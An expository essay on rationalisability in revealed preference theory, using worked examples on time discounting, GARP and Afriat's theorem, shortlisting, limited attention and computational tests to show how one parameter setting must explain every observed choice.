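# Rationalisability as a check on behavioural models: when some parameter setting explains every observed choice

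## What it means for a model to explain a choice

A behavioural model is a rule that predicts what a person will choose from a given set of options. Economists and psychologists use such models to describe how people shop, save, take risks or wait for a reward. Because people differ, nearly every model leaves some things open, such as how patient the person is or which goods they like best. These are the model's parameters. Given a record of someone's choices, a researcher can check whether any setting of the parameters would have made the model produce exactly those choices. If so, the choices are rationalisable by the model.

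A researcher can run the check without knowing in advance how patient anyone is. But a flexible enough model passes whatever people do, so a high pass rate can mean that the model is right or that it rules out almost nothing.

The idea comes from the economist Paul Samuelson. Economists of the 1930s explained purchases by utility, an inner measure of satisfaction that nobody could observe. In a 1938 paper, Samuelson complained that even the most modern analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He wanted a theory built on observed purchases. If someone buys A when B was affordable, the purchase reveals a preference for A, and later purchases should not contradict it. By 1947, according to Isaac's lecture notes, Samuelson had accepted that the two approaches could complement each other. Later economists worked out which patterns of purchases fit some utility function.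 Echenique (2019) traces that work in *New developments in revealed preference theory* to its best-known result, a condition on purchases called the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP).

### Models, parameters and data

A year before his paper on revealed preference, Samuelson proposed what became the standard model of how people choose between sooner and later rewards. According to *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), the model combines every motive for preferring sooner to later into a single number. That number can be written as a yearly discount factor, d. Money due in a year counts d times as much as the same money now, and money due in two years counts d² times as much. At d = 0.9, a payment of 100 a year from now is worth 90 today.

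A parameter setting assigns a value to everything the model leaves open. A model class is the set of all versions of the model that the permitted settings produce. If money counts linearly (200 is worth exactly twice 100) and d can be any number above 0 and up to 1, the class has one version for each value of d.

A parameter can be a ranking or a function as well as a number. In the basic theory of choice (Osborne and Rubinstein, *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, 2023), the parameter is the person's ranking of the options. Three options can be strictly ranked in six ways, so a model that allows only strict rankings has six versions. Other researchers leave a whole utility function open, including Echenique, Imai and Saito, who treat a model as a class of utility functions in *Testable Implications of Models of Intertemporal Choice*.

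A data set consists of all the recorded choices of one decision maker, with the options that were available each time. The options are included because a choice reveals nothing unless we know what the person turned down. How the researcher describes the options also matters. Osborne and Rubinstein repeat an old example about a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who picks salmon over steak. The waiter then mentions that the kitchen also has snails and frog's legs, both of which the diner detests, and the diner switches to steak. No ranking of the four dishes fits this behaviour. But the diner can take the longer menu as a sign of a better kitchen, and if the researcher lists good steak and doubtful steak as separate dishes, a ranking fits.

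### The definition

Write Θ for the set of permitted parameter settings, and number the choices k = 1, …, K. In choice k the person faced the options Aₖ and took xₖ. The data set is rationalisable if

*there is a setting θ in Θ such that, for every k, the model with setting θ picks xₖ from Aₖ.*

The compatible set contains every θ that passes this test for all K choices. Each choice rules out some settings, and if none remain, the set is empty and the data are not rationalisable.

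When a model leaves a person indifferent between options, "picks" could mean that the chosen option is the unique best one or just one of the best. Osborne and Rubinstein accept an explanation only if the chosen option is the unique best one, because someone indifferent between everything could have made any choices at all. Work on consumer purchases usually allows ties, as the definition in *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) does. A constant utility function then rationalises every data set, so, as *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* (2026) points out, rationalisation is meaningful only under an extra requirement. The usual requirement is local non-satiation, which means that close to any bundle of goods there is always a better one.

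A model explains a set of choices only if some permitted parameter setting would actually have produced them, and passing a simpler test does not always establish this. In *Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023) examined an earlier test for shoppers who overweight the present and know it. The test looked for parameters that solve the equations an optimal spending path must satisfy. For ordinary discounting, passing this test is equivalent to rationalisability. For present-biased shoppers, they proved that some data sets pass although no permitted setting generates them, partly because the equations treat as free some quantities that the utility function should fix.

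Rationalisable does not mean sensible. Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022), in *Bounded rationality is rare*, observe that in Samuelson's approach rationality coincides with rationalisability, and this usage invites confusion. Someone who always takes the most painful option on offer has perfectly rationalisable choices, as Osborne and Rubinstein remark. It works the other way round too: Frederick and colleagues report that people who violate the standard discounting model do not regard their choices as errors. (Game theory uses the same word for a different idea, a strategy that a player could defend as the best reply to some reasonable belief about what the others will do.)

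A parameter setting explains the observed choices if it is compatible with all of them, which the best-fitting setting may not be. Some setting always fits at least as well as the others, even when all of them fit badly, but there may be no compatible setting. Researchers who estimate a best fit also add random error terms to the economic theory, and Crawford and De Rock (2013) note that the combined model can then rationalise any set of observations. The error terms account for the choices the theory gets wrong, even if that is half of them.

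A model can rationalise every choice without correctly describing how the choices were made. Osborne and Rubinstein describe an employer who interviews candidates in alphabetical order and hires the first one who is good enough, or the last one if nobody is. The employer never looks for the best candidate. Yet every hire is consistent with choosing the highest candidate in a ranking that puts the good-enough candidates first, in alphabetical order, and the rest after them in reverse alphabetical order. An observer who found that ranking would predict the hires correctly but misdescribe how the employer made them. Samuelson was relaxed about this in his 1970 Nobel lecture. Physicists find it useful to treat a ball rolling down a slope as if it were minimising a certain integral, without supposing that the ball is calculating. That seems reasonable for prediction, but less so for learning what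 a person values.

### One setting for every choice, or one for all of them

The most important feature of the definition is the order of its two quantifiers, "there is" and "for every". Compare:

- For every choice there is a setting that explains it.
- There is one setting that explains every choice.

Only the second is rationalisability. The first is far weaker, because it lets the person become someone else between one question and the next.

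Suppose Ana makes four choices between sums of money, and we try to explain them with the linear model and a yearly discount factor d of at most 1. In choice 1 Ana prefers 100 now to 120 in a year, so 100 must exceed 120d, which means d must be below 100/120, or about 0.833. The other conditions follow in the same way. In choice 3 both payments are delayed, so the condition is 120d² > 100d, which simplifies to 120d > 100.

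| Choice | Ana takes | Ana turns down | Condition on d | Possible with d at most 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 now | 120 in a year | below 0.833 | yes |
| 2 | 130 in a year | 100 now | above 0.769 | yes |
| 3 | 120 in two years | 100 in a year | above 0.833 | yes |
| 4 | 90 in a year | 100 now | above 1.11 | no |

Three of the four choices can each be explained by some value of d. With a single value for all four, d = 0.8 gets choices 1 and 2 right, and d = 0.9 gets choices 2 and 3 right. No value gets more than two right, because choices 1 and 3 need d on opposite sides of 0.833. (At exactly d = 100/120, Ana would be indifferent in both, so a researcher who accepted ties could claim the first three choices with that one value.) The compatible set for all four choices is empty. The model therefore explains three quarters of Ana's choices if d can differ between choices, half if d is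 fixed at its best value, and none if a single value has to explain all four.

Choices 1 and 3 have the same structure as a well-documented reversal that Frederick and colleagues describe: a person may prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but also prefer 100 dollars now to 110 dollars tomorrow. Experimenters have found such reversals in people and in pigeons. The same review recounts a study in which Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want in a month, in a year or in ten years instead of 15 dollars now. The median answers were 20, 50 and 100 dollars. Each answer fits the discounting model perfectly, at yearly interest rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent. Those rates correspond to yearly discount factors of about 0.03, 0.30 and 0.83, and no single factor fits all three answers. Because these are group medians, they don't show that any one respondent was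 inconsistent, but they do show that fitting each answer with a separate rate means little.

The same thing happens when the parameter is a ranking. If someone takes a over b, b over c and c over a, each choice is easy to explain, but no ranking explains all three. Echenique gives an example of two shopping trips on which the shopper buys more of whichever good is cheaper. Each trip alone fits a simple utility function, but together they reveal contradictory preferences, and no utility function that always favours having more fits both. Almost all the restrictions such models impose are on how choices relate to each other, and a test that lets the parameter vary freely from choice to choice drops those restrictions.

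### Widening the class

Ana's compatible set stays empty even if we drop the assumption that she values money linearly. It is natural to suspect this assumption rather than the central one. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2014) stress in *Discounting Behavior* that discount rates properly apply to utility and not to sums of money, so treating the value of money as linear already assumes something about the person. Let u(100) and u(120) be what the two sums are worth to Ana, compared with receiving nothing. Choice 1 requires d to be below u(100)/u(120) and choice 3 requires d to be above it, so no value of d explains both choices, whatever her utility curve.

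Adding a second parameter lets one setting explain all three choices. Let b be a present-bias parameter that multiplies every delayed payoff, whatever the delay, so that a payment in one year is multiplied by bd and a payment in two years by bd². With b = 0.9 and d = 0.9, the 120 in a year in choice 1 is worth 120 × 0.81 = 97.2, so Ana takes the 100. In choice 2, the 130 is worth 105.3, so Ana waits. In choice 3, both payments carry the factor b, which cancels and leaves d = 0.9, above 0.833. With d at 0.9, any b between about 0.855 and 0.926 also works, so the compatible set for these three choices is a small region in the space of b and d.

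Echenique and colleagues tested ordinary discounting and present bias on two experiments in which people divided money between an earlier and a later date. They allowed any increasing, concave utility function instead of assuming that utility was linear in money. In the first experiment, 97 people made 45 decisions each. Ordinary discounting explained every choice made by 30 per cent of them, and allowing present bias added nobody. One reason is that most of the people whose choices it explained had never taken any money at the earliest date, and b makes no difference unless someone does. In the second experiment, with 1,060 people and 12 decisions each, ordinary discounting explained every choice made by 21 per cent. Allowing b to fall below 1 added six people, and also letting it exceed 1 added six more.

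That last detail concerns the permitted range, which researchers have to choose as part of the model class. Papers differ on this choice. Echenique keeps the discount factor at or below 1. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) caps the present-bias parameter at 1 but lets the discount factor go higher because the horizon is finite. Frederick and colleagues regard positive discounting as a common assumption rather than a core feature of the model, and they cite evidence against it. Most people asked prefer a rising wage to a falling one, and many would rather take a loss immediately than wait for it. Choice 4 may be unusual, but a researcher who excludes it by capping d is adding a restriction that doesn't follow from the data.

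If we raise the cap to 1.2, each of the four choices can be explained on its own, including choice 4, and a d of 1.15 explains choices 2, 3 and 4 together. The share explained rises from three quarters to all when we test the choices singly, and from half to three quarters when one setting must explain them together, although Ana's choices haven't changed. No setting explains all four together, however far we widen the ranges of b and d, because Ana chose 90 in a year over 100 now, and 100 now over 120 in a year, which would make 90 in a year better than 120 in a year. In other cases, the range can decide the whole result. Echenique and Tserenjigmid relay a warning that if discount factors above 1 are allowed, the test for present-biased shoppers amounts to checking for GARP and no longer tests discounting in particular.

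Whether a model fails to explain a set of choices also depends on the class of models considered. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes purchases that violate GARP even though no two of them directly contradict each other. No complete and transitive preference explains them, but a complete, intransitive preference does. Researchers can usually find a wider class to try. Doyle (2013), in *Survey of time preference, delay discounting models*, counted more than twenty models of how people trade off money and delay.

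### Choices, people and populations

A reported share also depends on whether the researcher counts choices or people. If the researcher counts each choice separately and allows each its own setting, the linear model with d at most 1 explains 75 per cent of Ana's answers. In a count of people, Ana is one failure because the model doesn't explain all her answers. The hit rate is the share of people whose whole data sets pass. It means little without the area, which is the share of all possible data sets that would pass.

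Counting the people whose every choice a model can explain is a strict standard, and it gets stricter as the record grows, because each further choice can only shrink the set of compatible parameter settings. Gauthier (2025), in *Exponential Discounting under Partial Efficiency*, applied this standard to two years of grocery purchases by 494 households, requiring one utility function and one discount factor per household across all periods. No household passed exactly. Gauthier then relaxed the model for each household just enough to admit some discount factor, and found that the range of admissible factors was only 0.005 wide on average. This narrow range may reflect the procedure rather than precise knowledge of people's patience, because relaxing a model only until something fits tends to leave a narrow range.

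A model can explain each person's choices separately even when no single setting explains everyone's. Suppose Ben's choices all fit a d of 0.7 and no d above 0.8, while Carla's fit only a d above 0.9. Each is rationalisable, but a model that assigns both of them the same discount factor can't explain their combined choices. A population model can also be more lenient than a count of individuals. Aguiar and Kashaev (2018), in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, found that 84.3 per cent of single-person households were inconsistent with ordinary discounting when tested one by one. When they let quarterly discount factors vary between households, from 0.975 to 1, and allowed for errors in the recorded data, they could no longer reject the model for the population (p = 0.166). Both results are correct, but the second is a weaker kind of success, because it shows only that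 measurement error could account for the failures, not that some setting explains each household's choices.

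## Testing whether one parameter setting explains all of a person's choices

To test a model on one person's choices, a researcher checks whether any parameter setting explains all of them. There are infinitely many possible discount factors and utility functions, so researchers turn each choice into a condition on the parameters and check whether all the conditions can hold at once. With one numerical parameter, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. For some models of limited attention, nobody knows a fast method that works on every data set.

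### One number

Each of Ana's choices put a bound on her discount factor, and the same method works for other parameters. Suppose a resident is choosing between plans to clean up local streams, and we assume that a plan is worth w dollars per mile restored, minus its price. *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program* (Banzhaf, 2026) starts from a model of this type, with several characteristics instead of one.

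If the resident takes 10 miles for 30 dollars over no plan, 10w − 30 must be at least 0, so w is at least 3. If they also take that plan over 20 miles for 80 dollars, then 10w − 30 ≥ 20w − 80, so w is at most 5. The compatible set is now the interval from 3 to 5. Suppose they then choose no plan over 5 miles for 10 dollars. That requires w to be at most 2, so the compatible set is empty.

A researcher needs only the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. The choices pass if the lower bound is at or below the upper one (or strictly below it, if ties don't count). When they fail, two choices are always enough to show why, and here those are the first and the last.

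This relies on each choice leaving a single interval, which it doesn't always do. Suppose a deal requires someone to pay 100 now, receive 230 in a year and pay 132 in two years. If money counts linearly, the deal is worth −100 + 230d − 132d², which is positive only when d is between about 0.833 and 0.909. A person who refuses may have a d either below or above that range. The researcher then has to keep both pieces and intersect them with the values the other choices allow, because a single pair of bounds would give the wrong answer.

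### Purchases under a budget

Most tests of consumer choice do not assume a particular form for the utility function, so there is no single parameter to bound. Sydney Afriat solved this problem in 1967, and Hal Varian gave the result its modern form in 1982.

On each trip k of K, a shopper faces prices pₖ and buys bundle xₖ. At those prices, bundle j would have cost pₖ·xⱼ. If pₖ·xⱼ ≤ pₖ·xₖ, the shopper could have afforded bundle j but bought bundle k, which directly reveals that k is at least as good as j to them. If bundle j would have cost strictly less, the preference is strict, because the shopper could have improved on j with the money left over. GARP forbids any chain of these comparisons that leads from a bundle back to itself and includes a strict preference.

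Afriat's theorem states that, for positive prices, the following are equivalent:

1. Some locally non-satiated utility function rationalises the purchases.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers Uₖ and λₖ, with every λₖ positive, such that Uⱼ ≤ Uₖ + λₖ(pₖ·xⱼ − pₖ·xₖ) for every j and k.
4. Some continuous, increasing and concave utility function rationalises the purchases.

In the inequalities, Uₖ is the utility of bundle k and λₖ is the value of a little extra money on trip k. So instead of searching through all possible utility functions, we can search for 2K numbers. The fourth statement implies that purchases can never show that a shopper's utility function isn't concave, because if any locally non-satiated function fits them, a concave one does too. Banzhaf notes that concavity does add a testable restriction when people choose from a list of separate alternatives instead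 of buying any quantities they can afford.

To check GARP, a researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Work out what every bundle would have cost at the prices of every trip, and record each direct comparison, marking the strict ones.
2. Add the indirect comparisons. Whenever i leads to j and j leads to k, record that i leads to k, and continue until there is nothing left to add. Mathematicians call the result the transitive closure.
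3. Search for a cycle. For every i that leads to j, look at whether trip j strictly reveals j to be better than i. If it ever does, GARP fails.

Suppose tea costs 2 and coffee costs 1, and a shopper buys 2 units of tea and 1 of coffee, spending 5. The next week tea costs 1 and coffee costs 2, and the shopper buys 1 unit of tea and 2 of coffee, again spending 5. In each week the other week's bundle would have cost only 4. The two choices therefore imply that each bundle is strictly better than the other, which violates GARP. The inequalities also fail, because they require U₂ ≤ U₁ − λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − λ₂, so each utility would have to be lower than the other.

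The original choices violate GARP because the shopper buys more of whichever drink is more expensive. If we swap the two bundles, so that the shopper buys more of the cheaper drink each week, each purchase costs 4 and the other bundle would have cost 5. Neither choice then reveals a preference between the bundles, so GARP holds. The values U₁ = U₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfy the inequalities, and from them we can build a utility function that explains both purchases. It is the smaller of 2t + c and t + 2c, where t and c are the units of tea and coffee.

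The second step of the algorithm matters once there are three goods. In the next example the shopper spends 5 on each of three trips. Each row shows what the three bundles would cost at one trip's prices.

| Trip and prices | Bundle 1: (2, 1, 0) | Bundle 2: (0, 2, 1) | Bundle 3: (1, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip 1: (2, 1, 2) | **5** | 4 | 6 |
| Trip 2: (2, 2, 1) | 6 | **5** | 4 |
| Trip 3: (1, 2, 2) | 4 | 6 | **5** |

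The shopper reveals a preference for bundle 1 over bundle 2 on trip 1, for bundle 2 over bundle 3 on trip 2, and for bundle 3 over bundle 1 on trip 3. These preferences form a cycle, even though no two trips contradict each other. A researcher who compared the trips only in pairs would wrongly conclude that the shopper's choices are consistent.

A standard way of computing the transitive closure takes about K³ steps for K purchases, so a hundred purchases need about a million steps, which a computer can do quickly. The algorithm gives only a pass or a fail, so researchers use an efficiency index to measure how serious a failure is.

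### Choices from menus

When people choose from menus of separate options, there are no prices to compare. In these cases, researchers often use theorems that let them check a condition on the choices themselves, called an axiom, instead of searching for a parameter setting. The theorems in this part assume that we know what the person would choose from every possible menu.

In the model of rational choice, a person has one strict ranking and takes the highest-ranked option on every menu. Choices fit this model exactly when they satisfy property α: if someone chooses x from a menu, they also choose x from any smaller menu that contains it. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that property α is sufficient by building the ranking. The choice from the full menu goes first, the choice from the remaining options goes second, and so on until no options are left. For any menu, the person chose its highest-ranked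 option from a set that included all its other options, so by property α they also choose it from that menu.

Suppose a commuter has three routes to work, and roadworks sometimes close one of them. With A and B open they take A, with B and C open they take B, and with A and C open they take C. With all three open they take A. Property α fails, because the commuter takes A from the full menu but not when only A and C are open. Cycles like this are common. *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2007) cites an experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden in which 64 per cent of subjects produced at least one cycle among three options.

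Manzini and Mariotti propose that people choose in two rounds, which they call the rational shortlist method. A first criterion removes every option that is worse than some other option on the menu, and a second criterion picks from the rest. An investor might discard portfolios that are too risky compared with the others and then take the one with the highest expected return. The same two criteria apply, in the same order, to every menu. Each criterion may leave some pairs unranked, and the only requirement is that it never ranks x above y and also y above x.

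In their explanation of the commuter's cycle, the commuter compares routes first by traffic and then by length. Route B has less traffic than C, and the commuter finds the other traffic comparisons too hard to make. Route C is shorter than A, which is shorter than B.

Limited attention is a different explanation. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) write in *Revealed Attention* that the usual reasoning about revealed preference assumes people consider every option, although research in marketing and psychology shows that shoppers overlook many brands. In their model, a person has a strict ranking and chooses the best option they notice. What they notice can differ from menu to menu, but removing an option they had overlooked must not change which options they notice. Without some such condition, the model would explain any set of choices, since we could always claim that the person noticed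 only what they chose.

*Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) applies this model to the same cycle. The commuter ranks A above B and B above C, but overlooks A when only A and C are open. The table shows both explanations.

| Open routes | Route taken | Routes left after comparing traffic | Routes noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | A, B | A, B |
| B, C | B | B | B, C |
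| A, C | C | A, C | C |
| A, B, C | A | A, B | A, B |

Manzini and Mariotti proved that two conditions together characterise shortlisting. Expansion requires that someone who chooses x from each of two menus also chooses x from the menu that combines them. Weak WARP is so named because it relaxes the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference (WARP), which forbids choosing x when y is available on one menu and y when x is available on another. In their restaurant example of Weak WARP, a diner who chooses steak when the menu has only steak and fish, and again when it also has a long list of pizzas, doesn't choose fish when it has steak, fish and only some of those pizzas.

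Shortlisting requires this whether steak beats fish on the first criterion or the second. If steak wins on the first, you never choose fish when steak is available. If it wins on the second, nothing on the long menu removed steak in the first round, so nothing on the shorter menu can either, and steak then beats fish in the second round.

When both conditions hold, Manzini and Mariotti also show how to construct the criteria. In the first round, x removes y if the person never chooses y when x is available. In the second, x ranks above y if the person chooses x when those are the only two options. For the commuter, this means that A removes B and B removes C, a slightly different explanation from traffic and length. All the removals happen at once, so B removes C even though A removes B, and only A is left when all three routes are open.

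To test for limited attention, we check whether removing an option the person didn't choose changes their choice. If someone chooses x from a menu but switches when we remove z, they must have noticed z, so they rank x above it. Masatlioglu and colleagues proved that the model explains the choices if these comparisons never form a cycle. Giarlotta and colleagues state the same condition as WARP with limited attention. Every menu S must contain an option x such that, on any menu T that includes x, if the person's choice from T belongs to S and changes when we remove x, then that choice was x itself. The person's best option in S meets this condition, because if removing it changes the choice, they had noticed it and wouldn't have chosen anything else in S over it. In the commuter's case, closing B changes the choice from A to C, so A ranks above B. Closing C doesn't change the choice, so there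 is only one comparison, which can't form a cycle, and the model explains the choices.

Both models explain the cycle, but limited attention allows more patterns of choice. Suppose another commuter takes B whenever B and one other route are open, but takes A when all three are open. Limited attention can explain this, but shortlisting can't, because Expansion implies that they take B from the full menu. With three routes there are 24 possible ways of choosing from all the menus (two possibilities for each pair and three for the full menu). Rational choice explains 6 of them, shortlisting explains 12 and limited attention explains all 24. This fits Carpentiere and Petralia's (2025) view that limited attention is hardly testable in experiments with few alternatives.

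### When some menus are missing

Few real data sets cover every menu. With ten options, an experimenter would have to ask each person 1,013 questions to cover them all, according to *Bounded rationality and limited data sets* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2021). De Clippel and Rozen show that choices can satisfy an axiom on the observed menus even when the model can't explain those choices.

Suppose we had observed the first commuter only when two routes were open. Property α concerns smaller menus inside larger ones, and none of these three menus lies inside another, so the property holds trivially. Yet no ranking can rationalise the choices, because the commuter rejects each route when it is paired with one of the others. For the same reason, any choice the commuter makes when all three routes are open will violate the property.

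An easy remedy for rational choice is to look for the ranking itself. We find an option that the person never passed over for another, put it at the top, then remove it and repeat with the rest. If we get through all the options, the resulting ranking explains every observed choice and predicts a choice from every menu we didn't observe. If we reach a point where the person passed over every remaining option for another remaining one, no ranking explains the choices. This happens at once with the three pairs of routes, since the commuter passed over each route for another.

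A model of limited attention must include a rule for what the person notices on every menu, including menus they were never offered. A ranking and a list of what they noticed on each observed menu therefore aren't enough to show that the model explains their choices. De Clippel and Rozen give an example with five options and six observed menus.

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| a, e | e |
| e, f | f |
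| a, b, d | d |
| a, d, e | a |
| b, d, e | b |
| b, e, f | e |

The model appears at first to fit. Suppose the person ranks the options a, d, e, b, f from best to worst, and on each menu notices only the option they choose and anything ranked below it. This reproduces all six choices and satisfies the condition on attention wherever that condition links two of the observed menus.

No permitted parameter setting produces all six choices, because the person would have to choose both b and d from a menu of just those two options. Removing d from the menu of a, d and e changes the choice from a to e, so the person noticed d and ranks a above it. In the same way, removing b from the menu of b, e and f shows that they rank e above b. They chose d from a, b and d, so they can't have noticed a, which they would have preferred. Removing an option they didn't notice leaves their attention unchanged,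 so they would still choose d from b and d alone. But they chose b from b, d and e, so they can't have noticed e, and they would still choose b once e is removed.

De Clippel and Rozen find this mistake in several earlier papers, including Manzini and Mariotti's extension of shortlisting to incomplete data. A milder version appears in recent work by Akgün and Gerasimou, who define attention on every menu but apply the condition about overlooked options only when people actually saw the larger menu. In one of the experiments they analyse, people chose among five knitted ponchos, seeing two, four or all five at a time, but never three.

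Limited attention cannot explain someone's choices if they choose a different poncho from each of the five menus of four, and each of these ponchos loses to another from its menu when only those two are available. If the person chose x from a menu of four but chooses y when only x and y are available, they must have noticed at least one of the other two ponchos and ranked x above it, because removing two overlooked ponchos would not have changed their choice. The same reasoning applies to all five ponchos, so each must rank above another, which is impossible for the lowest-ranked one. Akgün and Gerasimou's test can still pass these choices, because going from four ponchos to two involves an unobserved menu of three, and the test imposes no condition in that case. A high pass rate for limited attention in that experiment is therefore partly a product of the test.

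### Letting a computer search

When there is no simple axiom to check, researchers can use a general-purpose solver to test the conditions. The kind of solver they need depends mostly on whether the unknowns are numbers or rankings.

Linear programming can run the test when the unknowns are numbers and the conditions are linear inequalities. Afriat's inequalities have this form, and so does the stream example if the plans also affect forests and birds and each characteristic has one unknown value. Solvers can handle thousands of unknowns, and they can find the range of values consistent with the choices as well as test whether any values are. Banzhaf used a linear program to find the lowest and highest values of a set of improvements to Appalachian streams, forests and bird populations that were consistent with households' survey answers. For the average household, the range was 44 to 210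 dollars. A conventional statistical model gave 49 dollars but relied on stronger assumptions. Banzhaf had to add small errors to make some households fit, but 88 per cent of households needed none.

Rankings require integer programming, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. For every two options i and j, let r(i, j) be 1 if the person ranks i above j and 0 if not. We require r(i, j) + r(j, i) = 1 for every two options and, to rule out cycles, r(i, j) + r(j, k) + r(k, i) ≤ 2 for every three. Under rational choice, the commuter's three choices between pairs mean that r(A, B), r(B, C) and r(C, A) must all be 1. Their sum is 3, which exceeds the limit of 2, so the program has no solution.

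A theorem by de Clippel and Rozen lets the same program test limited attention correctly on incomplete data. If a person chose differently from two observed menus S and T, although both chosen options were on both menus, then under the model either the choice from S ranks above some option in S but not T, or the choice from T ranks above some option in T but not S. The model explains the data exactly when one ranking satisfies all of these conditions. In the program, each condition requires certain r's to add up to at least 1. For the six menus above, the requirements are r(a, d) = 1, r(e, b) = 1 and r(d, a) + r(b, e) ≥ 1. The first two make both terms of the third zero, so the solver finds the contradiction without anyone having to identify the missing menu.

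Constraint programming is more flexible, because the unknowns can be whole relations or sets and the conditions can take almost any logical form. The researcher lists the unknowns, their possible values and the conditions. The solver then alternates between propagation and search. Propagation rules out values that can't be part of any solution. Search tries one of the remaining values and goes back if it leads to a contradiction. Akgün and Gerasimou illustrate propagation with two whole numbers from 1 to 10 that must differ by more than 5. Neither number can be 5 or 6, so the solver can discard those values before searching.

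Applied to the commuter's cycle, the method finds every version of shortlisting that fits. A criterion can rank each of the three pairs of routes one way, the other way or not at all, so there are 27 possible first criteria and 27 possible second ones, or 729 combinations. Propagation uses the fact that a route the commuter takes must have survived the first round. So B can't remove A, C can't remove B, and neither A nor C can remove the other. The only removals still possible are of B by A and of C by B, which leaves four candidates for the first criterion. The solver then searches through them:

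- **No removals.** The second criterion has to rank A above B, B above C and C above A. With all three routes open, every route loses to another and nothing remains. The solver goes back.
- **Only A removes B.** With all three open, A and C survive. The second criterion must rank C above A to explain the choice between those two, so the commuter would take C instead of A. The solver goes back again.
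- **Only B removes C.** This works if the second criterion ranks A above B and C above A. It can treat B and C in any of three ways, which gives three solutions.
- **Both removals.** With all three open, only A survives. The second criterion must rank C above A and is free on the other two pairs, which gives nine solutions.

Akgün and Gerasimou list the same twelve solutions. They also find eleven combinations of a ranking and an attention rule that explain the cycle. All eleven rank A above B, but C can come first, second or last.

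Without propagation, the number of combinations to search quickly becomes unmanageable. Shortlisting has 531,441 pairs of criteria with four options and about 3.5 billion with five. For limited attention with four options, Akgün and Gerasimou count 630,118,440 combinations to search for each person. Their solver still processed both of their experiments, with four and five options, in a few hours on an ordinary laptop.

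This probably wouldn't work for much larger data sets. De Clippel and Rozen proved that on incomplete data, testing either shortlisting or limited attention is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every data set, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The difficulty comes from the either-or conditions. If we learn only that a ranks above b or d ranks above e, we may have to try both possibilities, and with thirty such conditions there are over a billion combinations. Some other departures from rational choice are easier to test. In one theory that de Clippel and Rozen examine, people overlook options only when a menu is too long. Its conditions are simple comparisons, so we can test it in the same way as rational choice, by building a ranking from the top.

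Shortlisting is also easier to test with complete data, because a computer can check Expansion and Weak WARP directly. Akgün and Gerasimou cite a fast pass-or-fail test by Thomas Demuynck. This is consistent with the hardness result, which concerns incomplete data, where an explanation must extend to the missing menus.

An experimenter can also avoid most of the difficulty by choosing the menus well. De Clippel and Rozen show that shortlisting is easy to test if the data include every pair of options, plus the menu of three wherever the choices between pairs form a cycle. The experimenter could ask about all the pairs first and then add only the menus of three that are needed. For limited attention, it is enough to include the menu of shared options whenever two menus lead to conflicting choices. In the example with six menus, that would have meant adding three pairs: a and d, b and d, and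 b and e.

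## Letting the parameter change from choice to choice

The tests in the previous section check whether one parameter setting explains all of a person's choices. A weaker test allows each choice its own setting and measures the share of choices that can be explained. A share of 100 per cent then means little, because a choice counts against the model only if no permitted setting would produce it.

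If the model leaves the whole ranking open, a ranking with the chosen option at the top explains any single choice. A single shopping trip can't violate GARP either, since a violation takes at least two trips.

Models with more structure do exclude some choices. No discount factor up to 1 can explain Ana choosing 90 in a year over 100 today, because the 100 is both larger and sooner. Economists call the 90 a dominated option, meaning that a single alternative is better at every permitted setting. A model can also exclude an option that no single alternative dominates. Suppose Ana can have 100 now, 100 in a year, or 40 now and another 40 in a year. If utility is linear in money, the split is worth 40 + 40d, where d is the discount factor. That is less than 100 now when d is below 1.5, and less than 100 in a year when d is above 0.67, so no value of d makes the split the best option. If utility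 is instead the square root of money, the split is the best option at d = 0.9.

The choice-by-choice check tests the permitted range of the parameters and the form of the utility function. It can also reveal errors in the data, such as two options recorded the wrong way round, and motives that the model leaves out. For example, Ana might take the 90 because she wants the money out of reach until next year.

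*Decision Rules in Choice Under Risk* (Seror, 2026) gives an example of a missing motive. Three outcomes are equally likely. One gamble pays 20, 0 or 10 depending on the outcome, and the other pays 0, 11 or 20. Anyone who cares only about amounts and probabilities must prefer the second gamble, because it has the same chances of paying 0 and 20 but pays 11 instead of 10 the rest of the time. But someone who wants to avoid regret may compare the gambles outcome by outcome and take the first, because the second could leave them 20 worse off than the first, while the first could leave them at most 11 worse off than the second.

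Letting the parameter setting differ between people weakens the check less than letting it change from choice to choice, provided each person makes several choices. Crawford and De Rock point out that testing shoppers one at a time allows them to differ as much as possible, and that two purchases per shopper are enough to run the test. With only one purchase per shopper, a setting for each person is the same as a setting for each choice, so everyone passes.

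### Counting rankings

We can make the weak check informative by counting how many settings are needed to explain all the choices. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) did this for rankings in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*. They assume we know what a person chooses from every menu, and look for the shortest list of rankings that explains every choice, where a ranking explains a choice if it puts the chosen option above everything else on the menu. If one ranking is enough, the person is rational in the usual sense. The explanation gets weaker as the number of rankings needed grows.

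With N options, N rankings always suffice, since we can write one with each option at the top. Kalai and colleagues show that N − 1 are enough. They take any option b that the person doesn't choose from the full menu and, for each other option, write a ranking with that option first and b second. If the person chooses something other than b, the ranking with that option at the top explains the choice. If the person chooses b, the menu must be missing at least one option, and the ranking with a missing option first and b second explains the choice.

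The commuter in the previous section takes A over B, B over C and C over A, and takes A when all three routes are open. If we let b be route B, the two rankings are A, B, C and C, B, A. The first explains every choice except C over A, which the second explains. Two rankings are enough to explain any of the 24 possible ways of choosing among three routes. With ten options, nine rankings can explain any set of answers to all 1,013 questions. A model that allows as many rankings as needed therefore rules out no pattern of choices, even though it requires each choice to be the best available option under some ranking.

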